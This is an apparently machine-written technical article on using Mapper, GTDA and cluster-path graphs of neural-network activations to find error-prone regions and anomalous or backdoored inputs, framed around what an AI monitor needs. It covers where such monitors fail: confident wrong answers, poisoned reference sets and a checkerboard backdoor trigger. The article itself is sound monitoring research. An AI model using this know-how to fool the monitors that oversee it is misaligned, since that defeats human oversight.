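# Graphs of activation clusters for finding error-prone regions and anomalous inputs

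## Activations, output confidence and what a monitor needs to know

An activation cluster graph shows how a neural network groups its inputs. Each node is a group of inputs that produce similar numbers inside the network, and each edge joins two groups that share members, lie close together, or follow one another as the network computes its answer. Engineers and safety researchers build these graphs to find the kinds of input on which a model often fails, and to notice unusual inputs and outputs. A model also attaches a probability to its own answer, and it is much easier for a monitor (a program or person that watches a model in use) to distrust answers with a low probability, so a graph is worth building only if it improves on using that probability alone.

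### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it makes a convenient example. It receives a grey image as a list of 784 pixel values and returns ten scores, one for each digit. In between, the numbers pass through layers. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, define a layer by a formula that amounts to

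$$a^{(l)} = \varphi\left(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $a^{(l-1)}$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer. The layer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights $W^{(l)}$, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$ to each. Every number in the new list is the activation of one neuron. In the digit classifier, each layer between input and output has 256 neurons, so an image's activation vector at that layer is a list of 256 numbers. After training, the weights and constants are the same for every image, but the activation vector changes from image to image.

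A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is also a stack of layers, though more elaborate ones, but each layer produces a separate activation vector for every token. In a model with 32 layers, a question of 20 tokens gives 640 vectors. Placing that question on a map requires picking a layer and a token, or averaging several of the vectors.

### Output confidence

The digit classifier's last step turns its ten raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

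$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The digit with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability, $\max_k p_k$, is its output confidence. The exponential makes the confidence sensitive to changes in the scores. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Increasing the first score to 4 raises the confidence to 0.94. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave their classifier random noise, it returned digits with an average confidence of 91%.

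A language model applies the same softmax at every step, over its whole vocabulary, to get a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities (*Probabilities Are All You Need*, 2025). This product shrinks with length, however good the answer is. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12. Several other scores avoid this problem, but they can differ widely for the same answer. If an answer has four tokens with probability 0.99 and one with 0.40, the product is 0.38, while the geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.83. *Functional Entropy* (2026), a paper on code written by language models, lists both the geometric mean and the lowest token probability, which is 0.40 here. The reason for using the lowest is that a single doubtful token may be enough to make an answer unreliable. The plain average is 0.87, and *Probability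 is Not Enough* (2026) warns that it can be overconfident.

All of these count as output confidence because they need only the output probabilities. A percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is does not count. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) treat such self-reports as a separate family and consider them fragile. They also point out a complication specific to text. Many sentences can express the same meaning, so the probability of one wording can be low even when the content isn't in doubt.

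The opposite failure matters more to a monitor. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, went looking for answers that were confident and wrong even though the model could produce the right one. They kept only questions that a model consistently answered correctly, over one run that always took the likeliest token and five runs with some randomness. Then they put the same questions behind a harmless preamble, in which someone with a big school project asks for help with the tricky parts. One question was which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off. A version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, had given the correct answer, hydrogen chloride. With the preamble in place it answered hydrogen gas, with a probability of 0.98. (The probability is for the first token of the answer proper. Later tokens, the team noticed, often score high whether or not the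 answer is right.)

A monitor that accepts every answer with confidence above 0.9 would accept this one. A follow-up paper, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), found that between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers that models gave despite having the knowledge came with high certainty. The models were small by today's standards, so the exact range may not hold for current ones.

### Distance, clusters and the reference set

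Grouping activation vectors requires a measure of the distance between them. The usual choice is straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6) differ by 3 and 4, so they are 5 apart. The calculation is the same for vectors with 256 entries. Another common choice is the angle between the vectors, which ignores their length.

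Clustering means splitting a set of vectors into groups whose members lie near one another. The textbook method is k-means. The analyst picks a number of groups, k, and k starting centres. The algorithm assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, with k = 2 and poorly chosen starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, only the number 1 goes to the first centre. The other five go to the second, which moves to their average, 7.6. Now 2 and 3 are nearer to the first centre, so they join its group. The centres move to 2 and 11, and the algorithm stops with 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 10, 11 and 12 in the other, as anyone would have grouped them by eye. But k-means would also have returned two groups if the numbers had been spread evenly,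 so the existence of a cluster is weak evidence that the network makes a real distinction there.

Groups of nearby activation vectors can be meaningful because similar inputs tend to have similar vectors in a network's final hidden layer, the last one before the output. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) builds on this observation. Two inputs with close vectors are ones the network treats alike, though a person might find them quite different. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' vectors largely overlapped with the cats', since nothing in the training had required the network to tell the two apart.

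The monitor compares each new input with a reference set, which is the set of inputs used to build the clusters. Finding inputs that a model often gets wrong requires labels that give the right answers, while catching strange behaviour depends more on being able to trust that the model behaves normally on the reference set. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) assumes that a defender has a small set of samples on which the model behaves normally, and that set defines "normal". If tampered inputs have already slipped into the set, the definition also covers the model's behaviour on those inputs.

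(Joining clusters into a graph takes a further step. Mapper, a technique from topology that cuts the data into overlapping slices before clustering, is one recipe for it.)

### Scoring a detector

Each of these tools gives every input a suspicion score. Researchers mostly compare these scores by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one.

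If the suspicion score is 1 minus output confidence, less confident answers are more suspicious. Suppose three wrong answers have confidences of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.98, and three right answers have 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives nine pairs, and a pair is in the correct order when the wrong answer is less confident. The wrong answers at 0.55 and 0.70 are less confident than all three right answers, which gives six correctly ordered pairs. The wrong answer at 0.98 is less confident than only the right answer at 0.99, which gives one more. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in the correct order, here 7/9 or 0.78, with any tie counting as half a pair. A random score would average 0.5, and a score that ranks every wrong answer above every right one would get 1.

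AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so output confidence can help detect errors even when a model gives its wrong answers high confidence. The digit classifier's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86%, but Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting them because the right answers generally had even higher confidence. Output confidence is less useful when errors rank among the right answers, like the one at 0.98. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are. When they are very rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still produce far more false alarms than correct warnings.

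### Four questions about one input

All this assumes that someone has defined a bad case. There are at least four possible definitions, and people who build detectors switch between them.

Some inputs are of a kind that the model often answers wrongly. d'Eon and colleagues examined a classifier that sorts product reviews into positive and negative, and whose training sentences were all in English. They found that it consistently called Spanish reviews negative. The Spanish reviews are an error-prone region, meaning a coherent group of inputs with an error rate well above the model's overall rate, including on new data. Coherence matters because a list of the individual reviews on which the model does worst is useful for correcting labels but is little help in finding where the model is weak. When the team made such a list, they got almost nothing but labelling mistakes, such as a review filed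 under four or five stars that complained one star was too generous for a CD.

Another concern is that the input is unlike the reference set, which researchers call distribution shift. The input may show a familiar class in a new style, such as a cartoon of a dog when the reference set has photographs, or it may belong to a class the model has no label for, such as an airplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The classifier can only mislabel the airplane, but it may label the cartoon dog correctly, so whether an input is unfamiliar and whether the model mislabels it are separate questions. Li and colleagues argue that neither low confidence nor a large distance in activation space is the same as coming from a different distribution. In their account, low confidence means that the model is uncertain which of its labels to assign, and a large distance means that the input's features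 are far from those of the training data. The classifier may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

An adversarial input is one that somebody altered or wrote to make the model misbehave. A blurred road sign and a deliberately altered one might produce the same wrong answer, but the person who altered the second sign will try again.

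The last candidate concerns how the model processes an input. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could predict the same picture because a thief is going to tamper with the cameras. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a version that researchers can build, in which an image classifier outputs "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it contains a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained the model to associate with that label. ARC distinguishes detecting abnormal processing from detecting unusual inputs, since a model may process an innocuous input abnormally or an outlier normally. Detecting abnormal processing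 is attractive because a monitor may not need to understand the process to flag it, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes in its discussion of monitoring models in use.

A single Spanish review shows how the four questions differ. Suppose a customer writes a positive review in Spanish and the classifier labels it negative. The review is a kind of input that the model often gets wrong, but nobody altered it to mislead the model. Whether it is unlike the reference data depends on the reference set, which is a good reason to state that set before calling any input unfamiliar. The review is unlike the model's English training sentences, but not unlike the sample of Amazon reviews that d'Eon and colleagues used, which had enough Spanish in it for the pattern of errors to show up. Compared with other Spanish reviews, the model probably didn't reach its output in an unusual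 way, since it mishandles those reviews in the same way.

If a monitor only reports that an input is "suspicious", its user has to guess how to respond, because the remedy depends on the cause. An error-prone region calls for better training data, or for a person to check that kind of input. Distribution shift may need no action if the model still handles the shifted inputs well. An adversarial input calls for blocking whoever sent it, and an abnormal process calls for investigating the model itself.

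An activation cluster graph should help answer at least one of the four questions better than output confidence does. It plausibly can, because the digit classifier computes its ten probabilities from 256 activations, so the activation vector contains everything the probabilities reveal about an image and possibly a good deal more. But replacing those 256 numbers with cluster membership also discards most of the information, and the confidence score may already provide what remains. For instance, images halfway between a 4 and a 9 may well form a cluster with many errors, but they will tend to have low confidence too. The graph therefore has to carry added signal, meaning information about errors or anomalies that remains once output confidence is known.

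## How a graph of activation clusters is built

K-means sorts activation vectors into groups but doesn't record how the groups relate. Two groups of misclassified images might be adjacent, with a run of borderline images between them, or they might have nothing in common. An activation cluster graph records these relationships in its edges. It also allows an input to belong to several nodes at once, which k-means doesn't.

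Researchers more often look at activations in a t-SNE or UMAP plot than in a cluster graph. Both methods draw each vector as a dot on a flat page and try to keep near neighbours together. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two distorts some of the distances, and the viewer has to pick out the groups by eye. A cluster graph avoids this distortion by clustering the vectors in their original space. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) studied a language model that labels tweets as offensive or not. UMAP placed the offensive tweets in one compact group, while a cluster graph of the same vectors spread them over several connected regions. This difference alone doesn't show which picture is right, because a cluster graph can split what is really a single group. When a cluster graph is drawn, only the edges show how nodes are related, and two nodes may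 sit next to each other just because there was room on the page.

The term "activation graph" usually means something other than a graph of activation clusters. *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, by Purvine, Brown and colleagues, uses it for graphs whose nodes are the network's neurons and whose edges are the connections between them. Such a graph describes what happens inside the network for one input, while a cluster graph describes how the network arranges thousands of inputs.

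A graph can also have learned features as its nodes. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, an online article, builds such a graph for GPT-2-small, an early language model. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned library. Each direction is a feature, and ideally it stands for something a person can name. The article groups similar features with a variant of Mapper and labels each group with the words that most often trigger it. One stretch of the graph runs from "attributed to" and "associated with", through "connect" and "belong", to "in conjunction with" and "according to", which all express a relation. A follow-up notebook builds the graph from the features' own weights, rather than from how the features fire together on a body of text, and its graphs look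 a little different. Both kinds of graph map the model's concepts and have no nodes for individual inputs, such as a misclassified review, so finding error-prone inputs would take a further step, such as checking which features those inputs activate.

### Mapper

*Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* (Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson, 2007) introduced Mapper, the best-known method for building a cluster graph. The analyst first picks a lens, a function that gives each input one number, such as the length of its activation vector or the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The analyst then divides the range of the lens into overlapping intervals. For each interval separately, any clustering algorithm can be used to group the inputs whose lens values fall inside it, based on their full activation vectors. Each cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins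 any two nodes that share an input. Clusters from the same interval normally share no inputs, so edges connect clusters from different intervals, which can share inputs only because the intervals overlap.

Suppose the lens runs from $a$ to $b$ and the analyst wants $n$ intervals. With $\Delta = (b-a)/n$, a standard choice for the $s$-th interval is

$$J_s = \left[\,a + \left(s - 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}\right)\Delta,\;\; a + \left(s + \tfrac{p}{2}\right)\Delta\,\right].$$

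The overlap $p$ lengthens each interval by $p\Delta/2$ at either end, so neighbouring intervals share a strip of width $p\Delta$.

In this example, a two-class classifier receives ten inputs, and the lens is the probability of the correct class. The values are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.34, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. With $a = 0$, $b = 1$, three intervals and $p = 0.2$, neighbouring intervals overlap by about 0.067. Suppose the activation vectors in the lowest interval form two clumps and those in each of the other intervals form one.

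| Interval | Range | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.033 to 0.367 | A = {0.05, 0.10, 0.34} and B = {0.08, 0.12, 0.35} |
| 2 | 0.300 to 0.700 | C = {0.34, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65} |
| 3 | 0.633 to 1.033 | D = {0.65, 0.90, 0.95} |

The input at 0.34 belongs to both A and C, the one at 0.35 to both B and C, and the one at 0.65 to both C and D. The graph is therefore a Y with C at the fork. D, at the foot, contains inputs that the model classifies correctly. A and B, the arms, contain inputs that it misclassifies, because with two classes the model is wrong whenever it gives the correct class a probability below 0.5.

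A cut-off on the lens value alone could not have separated the two arms, because the six failures alternate between A and B when sorted by probability. Output confidence is even less useful, since the inputs at 0.05 and 0.95 both have a confidence of 0.95, although the model is wrong about the first and right about the second. If A turned out to be Spanish reviews and B sarcastic ones, they would need different remedies, and the graph would have separated them. Fibres of Failure, a method for finding error-prone regions, relies on graphs of this kind. This lens needs labels, so an analyst can compute it for a labelled reference set but not for a new input whose correct answer is unknown.

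### Nearest-neighbour graphs and GTDA

In a nearest-neighbour graph, every input is its own node, with edges to the k inputs whose activation vectors are closest to its own. The graph needs no lens or intervals. With k = 1 and four inputs at 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line, the inputs at 1 and 2 have edges to each other, the one at 4 has an edge to 2, and the one at 8 has an edge to 4. These edges join all four inputs in a single chain, even though the gaps keep doubling. An isolated input still gets k edges, so a monitor has to identify it by the length of its edges, not by a lack of neighbours.

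With thousands of inputs, a graph like this is too detailed to read. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) condenses it into a cluster graph with a method called GTDA (graph-based topological data analysis). GTDA is meant to use the probability of every class as a lens at the same time. Mapper allows several lenses, with boxes in place of intervals, but ten lenses with ten intervals each make ten billion boxes, nearly all of them empty. In the paper's trials, most of the graphs Mapper produced this way split into tiny pieces and single inputs.

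GTDA starts by smoothing the lenses over the nearest-neighbour graph, so that inputs with an edge between them don't have wildly different values. If $P$ is the table of class probabilities, with a row for each input, each smoothing step computes

$$P^{(i+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,P + \alpha\, D^{-1}A\,P^{(i)}.$$

The matrix $A$ records which inputs share an edge, and $D$ records how many edges each input has, so $D^{-1}A$ averages over an input's neighbours. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first step changes an input's probability for a class from 0.9 to 0.6 if its neighbours average 0.3. GTDA then rescales each lens to run from 0 to 1.

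The algorithm then splits each connected piece of the graph. It finds the lens whose values spread most widely within the piece and cuts that lens's range into two slightly overlapping halves. Each half may break into several connected pieces, which the algorithm splits in the same way until they are small enough. Because it cuts only along lenses on which the inputs in a piece differ, it doesn't produce billions of empty boxes. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on 1,000 points in a spiral with three classes. The first round gives 2 pieces, the second gives 7, and the procedure ends with 247.

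Many of those pieces are tiny, so GTDA merges each of these with its closest neighbour. The remaining pieces become nodes, and an edge joins any two that share an input. If a part of the graph with only a few nodes is still disconnected, GTDA adds a weaker edge to connect it to the rest. The user has to choose eight settings for the whole procedure.

| Setting | Suggested value |
|---|---|
| Size at which splitting stops | 5% of the smallest class |
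| Smallest spread of a lens that justifies a split | 0 or 0.001 |
| Overlap between the two halves | 0.01 |
| Size up to which a piece merges with a neighbour | 5 inputs |
| Size up to which a detached part gets an extra edge | 5 nodes |
| Weight $\alpha$ on the neighbours in smoothing | 0.5 |
| Number of smoothing steps | 5 or 10 |
| Distance for choosing what to merge | Largest difference between two inputs' smoothed probabilities |

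To compare GTDA with Mapper, Liu and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of about 13,000 photographs in ten easy classes such as golf balls, churches and gas pumps. They took a pretrained image network, retrained only its last layer, and gave both methods the activation vectors from the layer before it. Mapper sliced each of ten lenses into ten intervals with 10% overlap and clustered with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points in dense areas and discards isolated ones as noise. Mapper's graph had ten large components, one for each class, with no visible subgroups. About 28% of the images gave no information because they ended up in very small components or DBSCAN discarded them. The GTDA graph had visible subgroups of gas pumps with different looks and, near them, a cluster of seven images labeled "cassette player" that actually showed cars.

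The 28% is not a fair measure of Mapper in general, because Liu and colleagues ran it on Imagenette at one setting, with a clustering algorithm that can discard inputs. GTDA has merging steps designed to keep every input in the graph, and some of its edges exist only because of those steps. Mapper with a similar clean-up step might have done much better. The discovery of the seven cars is better evidence, since nobody designed the method to find them. On average the network misclassified only 1.3 of the seven, so a list of its errors would have missed most of them.

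### What such graphs have shown

In an image network, most layers produce a separate activation vector for each patch of the image. *TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) is a tool for browsing Mapper graphs of these vectors, one layer at a time. It uses the length of the vector as the lens. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *TopoAct* takes one random patch from each of 300,000 images. A user who selects a node sees pictures of what its activations respond to. According to Ballester and colleagues' summary, different branches of the graphs held activations for different features of the inputs. Because *TopoAct* used only one patch per image, the branches might depend on which patches were sampled.

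Purvine and colleagues checked this with 50,000 small photographs in ten classes and a ResNet-18 network. They built graphs from one random patch per image and from all the patches, and found similar branching in both. At the last convolutional layer, the graph has a central region of mixed classes, with branches running out from it that each contain mostly one class. The branches are less distinct in earlier layers. When the team used only patches showing the object, clear branches appeared one layer earlier. Background patches also separated by class in the last two layers, so the network was probably using the background to tell classes apart. This can help in finding failures, because a network that relies on the background may go wrong when an object appears somewhere unusual. The team saw the same kind of branches in four networks trained on ImageNet.

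Part of this pattern may come from geometry. The lens is the length of the vector, and the mixed centre of the graph holds the short vectors. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, while two vectors of length 10 can be 20 apart. A clustering algorithm with one fixed distance threshold, such as DBSCAN, will therefore tend to group short vectors together and split long ones, whether or not the network distinguishes between them. However, geometry can't explain the main finding, which is that the branches match the classes.

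To measure the match, Purvine and colleagues define the purity of a node as one divided by the number of classes in it, and average this over nodes to get the purity of a class. Purity rises with depth. The measure is harsh, since a node with 999 deer and one horse scores 0.5, the same as an evenly split node. A score based on the share of the largest class would distinguish these nodes, and Rair and colleagues use such a score in their work on tweets.

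*TopoAct* also produced graphs of word activations in BERT, an early transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The branches seemed to separate the meanings that similar words take on in different contexts. Rair and colleagues measured how well such graphs group inputs by label, using RoBERTa-Large, a relative of BERT that they had trained to spot offensive tweets. Five people had labelled each tweet, so the team could sort the tweets by how far the labellers agreed. They took one vector per tweet from the last hidden layer, divided each of six lenses into 40 intervals with 30% overlap, and examined the connected components of the graphs. The table gives the share of components in which at least 90% of the members had the same label.

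| Agreement among labellers | Pure by the model's answers | Pure by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 98.0% | 31.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 98.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 99.5% | 81.8% |

Small components can be pure by chance, but chance would also have raised purity in the human column. The components therefore follow the model's decisions, even on tweets that divided the people who labelled them. This is largely expected, since the model computes its answer directly from these vectors. If nearly every component near the output has a single predicted label, a new tweet's place in the graph mostly repeats the answer that the monitor already has. The graph is useful where the model's majority answer in a component differs from the human majority. This happened in about 22% of components on the most disputed tweets. Each of those components is a candidate for an error-prone region, but finding them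 required human labels.

### How far the graph depends on the analyst's choices

The graph in the ten-input example changes easily because each of its three edges depends on a single shared input. If the overlap $p$ is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the first interval ends at 0.342 and the third begins at 0.658. The first interval then loses the input at 0.35 and the third loses the one at 0.65, so two edges disappear. The Y-shaped graph splits into three pieces, with the failures in B cut off from everything else. An analyst who saw only this graph might conclude that B fails for a separate reason while A gradually merges into the borderline cases, but that conclusion would result entirely from the choice of overlap.

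Larger data sets have the same problem. In *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026) ran Mapper on points from a sheet with a hole, rolled into a spiral. A correct graph should have one loop for the hole, and arguably a second for the spiral. With 8 or 15 intervals the graph had one loop, but with 25 it had eleven. Beyond some point, cutting the data more finely adds spurious structure. On the tweets, Rair and colleagues found that more than 50 intervals left many isolated nodes, while fewer than 30 hid the finer connections. Too little overlap broke the graph up artificially, and too much filled it with near-duplicate nodes.

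They chose 40 intervals and 30% overlap after looking at the graphs, and Liu and colleagues also tune GTDA by eye. Tuning by eye is a reasonable way to get a legible graph, but it's risky for a monitor. An analyst who adjusts the settings until the classes separate nicely will get a graph that confirms the known classes, when the purpose was to find unknown groups. The range of workable settings can be wide, which is somewhat reassuring. On a network of Amazon products, Liu and colleagues found that the model confused routers with other networking products, and the confusion was visible at any stopping size between 100 and 200 and any overlap between 0.5% and 1.5%. With a larger overlap, such as 10%, different classes merged.

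In *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations*, Babus and Nasrin (2026) measured the effect of the settings more systematically by building Mapper graphs of motion-sensor recordings at 30 combinations of interval number and overlap and computing how much the graphs differed. Neighbouring settings generally gave similar graphs, while the coarsest settings, with seven intervals, gave graphs unlike the rest. They also trained classifiers on the graphs with and without the edges, which helps show whether a graph is more useful than a list of clusters. At the best settings, the edges raised the score from 0.80 to 0.83 on one set of recordings and lowered it from 0.85 to 0.84 on another. On a set of molecules, the score was 0.86 with scrambled edges and 0.84 with the real ones. All these differences are smaller than the variation from one test split to the next. The data were not activations,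 but any claim that the edges of an activation graph are informative should be tested with the same comparison.

The lens matters more for some conclusions than for others. Two of Rair and colleagues' six lenses were random directions, included as a baseline. For the most disputed tweets, purity averages 98% over all six lenses, with a standard deviation of only 2.4 points, so the random lenses can't have done much worse than the meaningful ones. The high purity evidently comes mostly from clustering in the full space. On the same tweets, the share of components in which the model agrees with the human majority averages 78%, with a standard deviation of 20 points across lenses, so the number of suspicious regions an analyst finds depends heavily on the lens. Rathore and colleagues call the choice of a good lens an open problem, and they relied on rules of thumb.

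The clustering rule can also create branches. An algorithm that must return a fixed number of clusters will cut an even cloud of points in two, just as k-means did with evenly spread numbers. If this happens in one interval but not in the next, the graph appears to fork. Rair and colleagues saw such artificial splits and switched to HDBSCAN, which adapts to the local density of points but discarded some tweets as noise. A monitor built on such a graph has no node for the discarded inputs, which are often the unusual ones.

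Less is known about how the graph changes when the same network is retrained from a different random start. Purvine and colleagues drew each of their Mapper graphs from a single trained model. They also trained 100 copies of ResNet-18 from different starting points, but compared them using persistent homology, which records how clumps and loops in a cloud of points appear and vanish as the distance threshold grows. The pattern of differences between layers was nearly the same in every copy, with a correlation of about 0.91. This is encouraging, but the measure also failed a standard test of whether it responds to large changes in a layer, so some of its stability may reflect insensitivity. Two copies could also have clouds of the same overall shape but sort individual images into different branches.

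Liu and colleagues also trained 100 models to see if the seven mislabelled cars would show up each time. In 74 of them, all seven images sat close together in one component with images of another class nearby, and at least four did so in every model. In 10,000 random draws of seven images, no group met the same conditions. This is a weaker test of random starts than it looks, because only the last layer was new in each model. The earlier layers produce the activation vectors, so the nearest-neighbour graph should have been practically identical each time, with only the lenses changing.

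### What theory guarantees, and how to choose the settings

Mapper approximates the Reeb graph, which is formed by cutting a solid shape into infinitely thin slices along the lens and shrinking each connected part of each slice to a point. The points join into a graph that shows where the shape branches and loops. Under ideal conditions, Mapper graphs converge to the Reeb graph as the amount of data grows. A related result, the nerve theorem, gives a condition under which a set of overlapping pieces has the same overall shape as the thing it covers. As *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) states it, every overlap between pieces must be free of gaps and holes. Nobody can check that condition with a finite sample of activation vectors.

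One response is to build a family of graphs, from fine intervals to coarse, as Multiscale Mapper does, and record which loops and components last over a wide range of scales. If two families of intervals differ only slightly, their records are guaranteed to differ only slightly. This guarantee covers the record of the whole family, but not any single graph in it. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) similarly follows clusters across all distance thresholds and across layers, but it tracks only how clusters form and merge, not loops. According to Sen and colleagues, no theory yet covers the combined effect of lens, intervals, overlap and clustering on the final graph.

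A branch that survives resampling may still be an artefact if the method creates it every time. Sen and colleagues drew 50 random resamples of the rolled-up sheet and counted the loops in each graph. The count varied by about 15% of its average for ordinary Mapper, but by only 9% for Ball Mapper, a variant that uses no lens and covers the data with balls of equal size. Yet in a separate test with added noise, Ball Mapper produced between 339 and 482 loops on a sheet that should have one or two, because its graph reflected the arrangement of the balls and not the shape of the data. On images of handwritten digits, with 64 numbers each, it produced more than 11,000 loops.

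Recent methods try to choose the settings automatically. G-Mapper, which *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (2025) describes, starts with one interval and keeps splitting any interval whose lens values fail a statistical test for a bell curve. The user doesn't need to set the number of intervals or the overlap. *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025), a study of banking data, searches for a range of settings in which the graph stays stable and uses a clustering algorithm that tunes itself. This range narrows the choice of settings but doesn't identify a single best one.

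*MAPLE* (2026), which uses Mapper to make predictions, has a criterion better suited to monitoring. It chooses the intervals by balancing two kinds of error. Wide intervals average over inputs that behave differently, while narrow ones hold too few inputs to average reliably. Under its assumptions, the best overlap lets each interval share half its members with the one before. Cross-validation, or testing on data held back from the fitting, sets the remaining tuning parameter. This improves on a bell-curve test or a stability search because it checks the graph's predictions on inputs that weren't used to build it. A graph meant to find failures would naturally predict the model's error rate on new inputs that land in each node. If two arms of a Y keep their high error rates on new inputs, the failures are real. If merging the arms would predict errors just as well, the fork may be an artefact.

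## Graphs of the path an input takes through layers and tokens

An edge in a Mapper graph means that two clusters share inputs, whereas an edge in a state-transition graph means that one cluster directly followed another while the network processed a single input. The nodes are still clusters of activation vectors, but each edge now has a direction and a probability of being followed.

A path can follow an input across layers or across tokens. An image passes through the layers in order, so its path records which cluster its vector falls in at each layer. Vectors from different layers aren't comparable, so each layer needs its own clusters. A path across layers therefore never returns to a cluster, and its length is fixed by the number of layers. In a language model, a path can also follow the text from token to token at a single layer. All tokens can then share one set of clusters, so the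 path grows with the text and can loop. A monitor might use either kind of path to detect when a model reached an ordinary-looking output by an unusual route.

### Paths across layers

Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, run k-means separately at each of a few chosen layers. They then describe an input by listing the index of its nearest cluster centre at each of those layers. For example, an image nearest to centre 2 at the first chosen layer, centre 5 at the second and centre 1 at the third has the path 2→5→1.

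To check that paths reflect what a network has learned, they trained one to rely on a known shortcut. The network had to tell cats from dogs, and most training images had a coloured patch, red for cats and blue for dogs. It classified 96.5% of similar test images correctly. When they randomised the patch colours, accuracy fell to 54%, so the network had learned almost nothing about the animals and was relying on the colours.

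The team grouped the activations of four layers into 2, 2, 2 and 3 clusters, which allows 24 paths. All but three of 10,000 images followed one of three paths.

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Nearly all blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Nearly all red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

In a graph, the second and third paths are the same through three layers and then split, with 84% of the images going to cluster 0 and 16% to cluster 2. An analyst who didn't know about the patches could have discovered them by looking at the images on each path.

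In this case, the full path adds little to what the last cluster shows, because each of the three paths ends in a different cluster. The last layer consists of only the two scores that determine the output probabilities. The mixed group probably contains the images with middling scores, which low output confidence would also identify.

A hair-colour classifier gives a better reason to include the earlier layers. Two of its paths, 4→0→0→2 and 3→0→0→2, lead to the answer "blond" and differ only at the first step. The first contains mostly darker-blond women against warm, earth-toned backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network misclassified as blond. The second contains platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, and none of the 32 images the paper shows is misclassified. A graph of only the last three layers would have merged the two groups. The network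 may be treating a warm background as a sign of blond hair, but a few dozen images are too few to confirm this.

Replacing vectors with cluster numbers also loses information about the answer. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a second classifier to predict the hair network's answer from the path alone. With five clusters per layer, it was right 81% of the time, compared with 71% when it used only the last layer's cluster. Increasing the last layer to 15 clusters raised accuracy to about 90%, and adding more hardly helped. The last layer holds the five scores from which the network picks its answer, so the original scores always determine the answer.

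Larger networks have far more possible paths. The team applied the method to a Vision Transformer, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, using 150,000 ImageNet pictures. They used 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters for four chosen layers, which allows 800,000 paths. The pictures followed 28,712 of them, or 3.6%. That percentage overstates how concentrated the pictures were, because 150,000 pictures could have followed at most 19% of the paths even if no two had shared one. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47% of the pictures.

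### Rare paths as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

A rare path might indicate an input unlike the reference set, but ordinary inputs can follow rare paths too. In the Vision Transformer, 53% of pictures fell outside the 1,000 most common paths and were spread over 27,712 others, an average of about three pictures per path. These were all ordinary ImageNet pictures, so a monitor that flagged everything outside the top 1,000 paths would flag more than half of normal inputs. A monitor could instead flag only paths absent from the reference set, but some new ordinary pictures will follow such paths too. A standard statistical estimate puts their share at roughly the share of reference pictures whose path no other reference picture followed.

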